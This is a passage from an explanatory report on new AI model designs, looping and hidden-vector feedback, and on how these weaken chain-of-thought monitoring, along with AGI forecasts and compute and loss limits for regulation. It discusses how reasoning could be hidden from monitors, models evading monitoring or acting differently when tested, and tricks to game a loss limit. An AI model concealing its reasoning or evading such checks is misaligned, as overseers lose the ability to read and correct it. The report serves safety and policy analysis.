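| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 43.8 | 45.6 | 42.4 | 46.4 |
| HumanEval, programming | 42.5 | 45.1 | 37.2 | 44.9 |
| MBPP, programming | 38.4 | 39.8 | 38.6 | 40.3 |

With feedback, the model performed nearly as well as an ordinary one trained on twice as much text. The extra passes raised the feedback model's training compute by 28%, so the ordinary model used about 1.6 times as much compute as the feedback model. This gain is larger than the controlled experiments found for looping, though these models are tiny and the comparison holds their size fixed.

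Feedback also often shortened the model's written reasoning on MATH-500 before instruction tuning, when the prompt had no worked examples. The effect was weaker after instruction tuning or with examples. Wang and colleagues suspect that the examples taught the model to spell everything out, because they came from ordinary models that had no other way to carry their working forward. If so, reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts might bring the shorter reasoning back, but they haven't tested this. Raschka points out that they also didn't check whether the shorter text was a less faithful account of the model's reasoning, or whether an ordinary model with more blocks would also write less.

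Reinforcement learning poses a technical problem for such models. Training often has to calculate how likely the current model is to write an answer that a slightly different version produced. An ordinary transformer can do that for all the tokens in parallel, but a model with feedback has to do the exact calculation one token at a time. Three passes gave a good approximation in small tests, but Wang and colleagues have not used it in reinforcement learning, so it remains unclear whether the design suits reasoning models.

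Other researchers are developing the idea. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) adds the previous vector to the token's embedding, while *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) also passes forward results from inside the stack. The second paper argues for feedback on the grounds that the final vector keeps information about all the tokens the model considered, and most of that information is lost when the model picks one.

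### How much a doubling could hide

The two kinds of design differ greatly in how much reasoning they could move out of the text. The table shows the longest series of block computations that could run without depending on a written token. It assumes a model with 100 blocks and a problem that takes 10,000 reasoning steps, each a single pass through the stack.

| Design | Longest series of blocks without text | Tokens written |
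|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 100 | 10,000 |
| Every block runs twice | 200 | 10,000 |
| Hidden vector passed along with each token | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Hidden vector in place of each token | 1,000,000 | none |

Doubling a model's depth per token doubles the sequence of computation that nobody can read. Passing hidden vectors between tokens makes that sequence 10,000 times as long, and readers may not notice because the model still produces text.

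Models write out their reasoning partly to make up for limited depth, but also for other reasons, such as checking their work. Doubling a model's depth may therefore not halve the number of tokens it needs. Zhipu's small looped model wrote only 2% to 15% less than its ordinary counterpart.

For some problems, however, doubling a model's depth lets it follow far more than twice as many steps. In the proofs about tracking cups, going from 40 layers to 80 raises the number of swaps a model can follow from 256 to about 262,000. The gain is only a factor of two when the steps can't be combined in pairs, as swaps can. Extra depth is therefore most likely to hide short reasoning that used to need a sentence or two and now fits into a single pass, and longer reasoning that the model can do in parallel. A plan with many steps that depend on one another would still have to appear in the text. This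 agrees with OpenAI's observation that Astra seems to have trouble concealing the reasoning that complex tasks require.

Pachocki's figure is reassuring only if depth means the longest path between one written token and the next. In that case, Astra can't be passing hidden vectors across tokens to any great extent. If depth means the number of blocks for a single token, the figure doesn't rule this out, because, as Wang and colleagues note, feedback doesn't make any individual step deeper. However, the reports about Astra concern looping, not this kind of feedback.

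### The case for alarm

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organization Redwood Research, had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. According to Hashim, Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines.

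These reactions came before or just as Pachocki gave his figure, and a model at most twice as deep as GPT-4 is far from neuralese. But many critics were worried less about Astra than about what would follow it. According to 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI新模型陷入失控争议，首席科学家回应*, Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, wasn't sure that Astra's reasoning was much harder to monitor than earlier models', but he feared that many more loops would make monitoring impossible. Several experts told Kahn that OpenAI's example would normalize the technique and that other companies would take it further.

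The experiments so far give developers little reason to go beyond two passes, although Zhipu plans deeper loops. Feedback across tokens looks more attractive because it adds almost no computation when the model is running and its measured gain is larger. But it would also make the model's reasoning far harder to read, and a norm that covered only looping would not apply to it.

### Whether stronger models simply write less

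Raschka doubts that looping obscures reasoning much. OpenAI has hidden most of its models' chains of thought from users since o1, so the dispute mainly concerns what developers can see. A looped model still writes a chain of thought, and a shorter chain may just mean that the model makes fewer mistakes and has less to correct. Astra uses fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol at the same accuracy, but Sol has the same advantage over the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, which needs 80% more tokens for similar performance. He argues that nobody considers Sol much less interpretable than Luna for that reason.

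The comparison with Luna is a good argument against blaming looping for short reasoning, but it is less reassuring about monitoring, because a monitor has less to read whatever the cause. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, and that a small model that thinks for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, though it uses more computation. The difference between Luna and Sol may therefore matter for monitoring.

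Astra's system card reports that the model's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, a decline that OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists among the most important facts about the launch. OpenAI attributes the decline partly to Astra's ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. Looping, a larger model or better training could each produce that ability, so the finding doesn't show which was responsible.

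### Pachocki's view and the later evidence

Pachocki agrees that readability is getting worse, but said in September that the reasons were "not contingent on architecture changes". In November he and his colleagues published evidence on those reasons in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They studied two indirect signs of trouble, which they acknowledge are imperfect: how well a model reasons without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. Models with a lower pretraining loss reasoned better without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over its chain of thought.

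This supports Pachocki's main point. If better prediction alone lets a model do more reasoning without writing it down, its reasoning will become harder to read even if every laboratory keeps the ordinary transformer. OpenAI's loss fell unusually fast in 2026, so the effect may already be substantial. draganover reaches a similar conclusion from several sources and wants all frontier laboratories to publish both their models' loss and how long a task the models can do without written reasoning.

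But the November study also found that some architectural changes improve models' ability to reason without writing text. Architecture is therefore one cause among several. This is consistent with the literal wording of Pachocki's September statement, but it supports the critics more than the statement's tone did. A laboratory could measure the size of each effect by comparing looped and ordinary models that have the same pretraining loss. Any remaining difference in how well they reason without text would be due to the design.

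The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also seen a decline. On 2 December, its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening in pre-release tests.

Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI would have to extend its monitoring of chains of thought, add methods such as monitoring the model's internal activity, or get models to write down more of their reasoning, according to Axios. Writing more would lose some of the savings that make stronger models attractive. If Sol had to write as much as Luna, for example, it would produce 80% more tokens for about the same result.

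## What researchers and forecasters expect

Laboratories test far more designs than they publish, so their researchers may base forecasts on results that nobody else has seen. But many of these researchers also run companies whose value depends on the forecasts. Academics usually have less money at stake but see less of the evidence.

### The case for a new design

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a survey of 475 researchers, about two-thirds of them academics. Seventy-six percent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across the full range of mental work.

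The survey provides little information about architecture, because "current approaches" could mean many things. A researcher who thought models needed better training could give the same answer as one who wanted to replace attention. Most respondents had probably also seen little of reasoning models, which were only a few months old.

Jerry Tworek, who worked on large-scale reinforcement learning at OpenAI, and Rohan Anil, a former leader of pretraining for Google's Gemini, founded Core Automation to develop a new architecture. In an interview reported in 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), Tworek argues that today's models stop learning once they are deployed. A model can use new information in its context, but loses it when the session ends. Developers can keep adjusting its parameters, but that takes a lot of data and can damage older abilities. Tworek wants an architecture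 with a built-in way to learn from experience.

None of the designs covered so far does this. The gated delta rule trains a small memory as the model reads, but that memory normally starts empty in each new conversation. Loss measurements and benchmark scores for current designs therefore can't show whether Tworek is right.

Anil's main concern, which is easier to test, is that a stack of at most about a hundred layers is too shallow. He thinks long chains of thought are a workaround for this. Looping adds depth directly, and its benefit in controlled experiments has been modest. Anil also insists that a new design must run efficiently on existing chips. Neither founder wants to discard the transformer entirely.

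Zuzanna Stamirowska, chief executive of the start-up Pathway, goes further, saying in the interview *What Comes After Transformers?* (Lorica, 2026) that transformers are poorly suited to learning from experience and that putting reasoning into words is not the best way to reason. Pathway's published model has 150 million parameters, about as many as the smallest GPT-2. The best design at that size often isn't the best at a larger one, so the model's results are a weak guide to how the approach would perform at the size of frontier models.

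The best-known critic is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and left Meta in late 2025 to start his own company. He favors systems that predict abstract representations of the world instead of the next token. In talks in 2023, he argued that errors must build up in a model that writes one token at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability

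(1 − *e*)ⁿ

If *e* is one in 10,000, the formula predicts that a 77,000-token answer would be correct about once in 2,200 attempts. Yet DeepSeek V3.2-Speciale averaged that many tokens per Codeforces problem and reached a high rating. The formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, but reasoning models often correct their errors. This weakens one of LeCun's arguments, but not his separate claim that models learn too little about the physical world from text alone.

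Some critics rely on proofs instead. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* argues that the transformer's worst properties are mathematical limits, and gives the example of a 70-billion-parameter model whose cache takes about 320 GB for a million tokens. The quadratic number of comparisons may well be unavoidable for some problems, but a cache that large is avoidable. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a larger model, needs 0.89 GB for the same length.

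Large laboratories are also investing in new designs. Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 transformer paper, left Google in June 2026 to lead architecture research at OpenAI, according to 虎嗅网's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026). Less than two years earlier, Google had spent about $2.7 billion on a deal that brought him and some of his colleagues back. Both companies evidently value such expertise, though Shazeer's work could as easily refine the transformer as replace it.

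### The case that current methods will go most of the way

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, the Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). In late 2025 he said that scaled-up versions of current systems would be at least a key component of AGI and might be all of it, though one or two more breakthroughs might be needed. His forecast is therefore compatible with an important change in architecture.

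Hassabis's co-founder Shane Legg puts the chance of "minimal AGI", a system that can do the mental tasks people typically can, before 2028 at above 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Hassabis has a stricter standard, and has suggested testing whether a model that knew only the science of 1911 could come up with general relativity. The two forecasts may therefore differ more in what they predict than in optimism. Legg's forecast has been unusually stable, since the mean of his estimate was already 2028 in 2011.

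Anthropic has made a similar prediction for early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that this will be clearly disproved by the middle of that year. The post also predicts that by early 2027 AI will roughly double the speed of research engineering at frontier companies, and will succeed more often than not at tasks that take a skilled engineer a full day.

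This more cautious forecast may still be slightly too optimistic. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of internal tasks of two to four hours without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026). A success rate above half on full-day tasks would require another large improvement within months. However, OpenAI's rate had just doubled in seven months, and the two measures may define tasks differently.

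Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also expect models to keep improving quickly, but they think the effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organizations adapt (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, November 2026). They see a widening gap between models' performance on tasks whose results software can check and on open-ended tasks, which is consistent with the evidence that progress sped up most in programming and mathematics. If they are right, a better architecture could raise benchmark scores for years before it changed most people's work. Hassabis and Legg could still be right about capabilities.

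### How earlier predictions have fared

In 2024, Tworek thought AGI might arrive in 2025. He expected large-scale reinforcement learning to be the last missing piece, but changed his mind after working on it. The method was important, as he had predicted, and raised scores enormously, but it did not go as far as he expected. So his current confidence that continual learning is the missing piece deserves some caution.

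In 2022 Jonathan Frankle, then chief scientist of the AI company MosaicML, publicly bet Sasha Rush of Cornell University that "a Transformer-like model" would still hold the state of the art in most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027. With less than four weeks left, Frankle looks almost certain to win. Nearly all leading models with published designs still use attention, and GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer.

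The remaining doubt is over what counts as "Transformer-like". In Ant Group's Ling model from October 2026, linear-attention layers outnumber other attention layers seven to one. The model keeps the transformer's residual stream and still alternates attention with feed-forward networks, so most people would probably call it Transformer-like, though someone who considers softmax attention essential might not. Rush could therefore lose the bet even though many layers now work as he might have hoped.

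Forecasters had trouble with the same wording. Metaculus, a prediction site, gave Frankle's side a 90% chance in February 2025, based on 16 forecasters. That August, Manifold's play-money market *Is attention all you need?* stood at only 56%, and one trader had asked whether hybrids would count. By April 2026, the market had risen to 64%. A trader had sold a position against transformers after deciding that researchers would mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning. That was a good prediction of where most of the gains would come from, although researchers kept looking for new designs.

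*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, predicts that in March 2027 its fictional leading laboratory will build a model that passes hidden vectors back to its early layers, so that it no longer has to reason only in text. Astra's reported looping came six months before that date, but looping within a token is a much smaller step. The full-bandwidth transformer of August 2026 is close to what the scenario describes, but only at 1 billion parameters, and no laboratory has said that it uses such feedback in a frontier model.

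The scenario has been less accurate about the length of tasks that AI can complete. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, Naam calculates that it predicted lengths 111 times those OpenAI measures in its own research work, and 114 times Google's. The forecast was based on METR's benchmark, whose tasks are tidier than ordinary research, so it could be right about the benchmark and still be wrong about useful work.

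### When AI searches for better designs

Past rates of progress could be a poor guide to future progress if AI takes over the search for architectures. A better design lets a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers may find an even better one.

If AI systems do AI research, whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Suppose a new design doubles the number of AI systems a laboratory can run as researchers. If each doubling of research effort more than doubles efficiency, each round brings a larger gain than the last and progress keeps accelerating. If it yields only half a doubling, successive rounds multiply efficiency by 2, 1.41, 1.19 and so on, and the total gain never exceeds fourfold.

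Nobody has measured this return reliably for language model design. Experiments also need chips, and twice as many AI researchers would have to share the same supply.

Automated searches for architectures are almost a decade old:

- Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google had a program train 12,800 image-recognition networks, up to 800 at a time, in 2016. Its best network slightly improved on the record for a standard set of small pictures.
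- In 2021 David So and colleagues, also at Google, used an evolutionary search to modify the transformer. Their design, Primer, cut training compute fourfold compared with the original T5 model at 500 million parameters. Most of the gain came from two simple changes, one of them a short convolution like the one in Kimi Linear.
- Yixiu Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, let language models propose, code and test new forms of linear attention. The system ran 1,773 experiments over 20,000 GPU-hours and found 106 designs that beat the human-designed ones it started from.

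The third search is the closest to what the feedback argument requires, because the system also decided what to try next. But it tested mostly on models of about 20 million parameters and checked promising designs at up to 340 million. A design that wins at this scale can lose at a larger one, as the Mamba-2 hybrids did in the Olmo experiments, so the search could easily choose the wrong design. It would also miss designs whose benefits appear only with a lot of compute, which may be the most valuable. As far as their developers have disclosed, none of the large open models described earlier uses any of the 106 designs.

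Laboratories now have far more AI labor. According to Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its agents worked 3.1 workdays for every human workday, a measure of time spent rather than useful results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a model into engineering and research. It notes that AI systems went from about 20% success in 2024 to near-perfect scores fifteen months later on a test of reproducing published results. Reproducing results is mostly engineering, since the researcher already knows what the result should be. Choosing which untested architecture deserves a large training run is harder to check and to practice.

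Pachocki, who knows OpenAI's unpublished results, thinks an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, much as AI brought a rush of new results in mathematics. He presents this as a possibility rather than a forecast. Huxiu (虎嗅网) adds that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has already contributed insights to pretraining. The analogy with mathematics is imperfect because a computer can check a proof in minutes, while testing a new architecture may take weeks on thousands of chips.

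If AI progress accelerated sharply, outsiders should be able to detect it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that, in simulated data, its method detected a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months. The dispute over Anthropic's speedup suggests that finding the cause would take longer.

### Why efficient designs weaken limits on compute

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Regulators like such thresholds because a developer can estimate compute before training starts, while nobody can reliably predict dangerous abilities.

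Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that rules that set thresholds on training assume that larger pretraining runs are the path to more advanced AI. A company can increase its models' abilities without crossing such a threshold by having them use more computation when they answer.

Architecture causes a similar problem. DeepSeek V3 uses only 37 billion parameters per token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European limit. If the sevenfold gain that the Ling team measured for sparse experts holds at this size, a dense model would need more than 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations to match it, well over the limit.

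How fast such a limit goes out of date depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is disputed. The table shows, under three estimates of that rate, how much compute would be enough to match a model that initially needed 10²⁵ operations.

| Estimated gain per year | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| 12% (Whitfill's rough correction) | 8.9 × 10²⁴ | 7.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 2.8-fold (Ho and colleagues, before the correction) | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
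| 6-fold (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²² |

Under the lowest estimate, the limit would still work fairly well after three years, but under the highest, more than 99% of the original compute would be unnecessary by then. A regulator could keep lowering the limit, but it would then cover many more developers, most of them far behind the frontier.

### Pachocki's proposal to limit loss

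A limit based on pretraining loss avoids part of this problem. If a new architecture lets a laboratory reach the same loss with half the compute, the model still reaches the limit. For this reason, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, considers loss a much better basis than compute alone, in comments quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase.

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on loss and other measurements. They would promise not to cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, and would then set further limits in the same way. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presents the idea as a way to develop the safety standards that laboratories agreed to establish under a White House accord.

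Pachocki did not name a value for the first limit. However, Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes him as expecting "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's unnamed internal model is at about 0.76. At the pace that Cotra and Denain calculated for 2026, loss would fall from there to 0.70 in less than five months and to 0.68 in just over six. At the pace of 2022 to 2025, the same drop would take about three years. If the faster pace continues, developers would have to agree on a limit very soon for it to have an effect at that level.

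The expected jump is extrapolated from one company's models. Pachocki says he doesn't know which capabilities will appear, and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had so far predicted which ones would appear at which loss. A limit at 0.70 would therefore be a precaution, with no known danger at that exact point.

### What a loss limit would miss

Kaplan welcomed the proposal and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks of using it as a limit (凤凰网科技, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026).

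Loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, even though o3 scores higher on Anthropic's internal capability index (149 versus 137).

Developers could also easily make loss look worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has infinite loss on any text that contains a Z, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would spot this trick, but subtler ones could be hard to tell apart from legitimate changes, such as a new tokenizer or training the model to predict several tokens at once.

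Kaplan's third concern is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Comparing models from different laboratories is harder than comparing models from the same one. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose a passage has 1,000 tokens in one system and 1,300 in the other, and two models predict it equally well. If the first model has a loss of 0.76 per token, the second has a loss of 0.58 and would appear to have passed the limit already. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters solves this if everyone uses the same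 text. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could create a shared test fairly easily.

They are more worried about what happens while a limit is in force. Laboratories could keep finding better architectures and training methods on small models without using them in a large one. If efficiency improved sixfold during a one-year pause, the first large run afterward could use all of that gain at once. The methods could also leak to a company that had never agreed to the limit. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic raises the same problem.

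Larsen and colleagues therefore want to restrict research on pretraining methods as well as large training runs. The research restrictions would be much harder to enforce, because a 20-million-parameter experiment needs very little hardware. They still favor a loss limit even on its own, since a temporary delay gives people more time to prepare. But they think it plausible that further training could turn an existing base model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably help build smarter systems despite the limit.

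A loss limit also applies equally to very different architectures. A laboratory could hold loss at 0.70 and switch to a design that passes hidden vectors between tokens. The new model might stay within the limit, but people could read much less of its reasoning. More efficient attention could let a model work for longer at the same loss.

Alongside loss, Kaplan suggests tracking a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He thinks these measures could work with the recommendations of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for slowing frontier development, which include principles for legislation (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Measuring how well a model evades monitoring could reveal a change in architecture that loss doesn't reflect, but only if the model doesn't recognize the test and behave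 differently. Pachocki's proposal also leaves open who would judge whether a laboratory had crossed a limit or reached the milestone.
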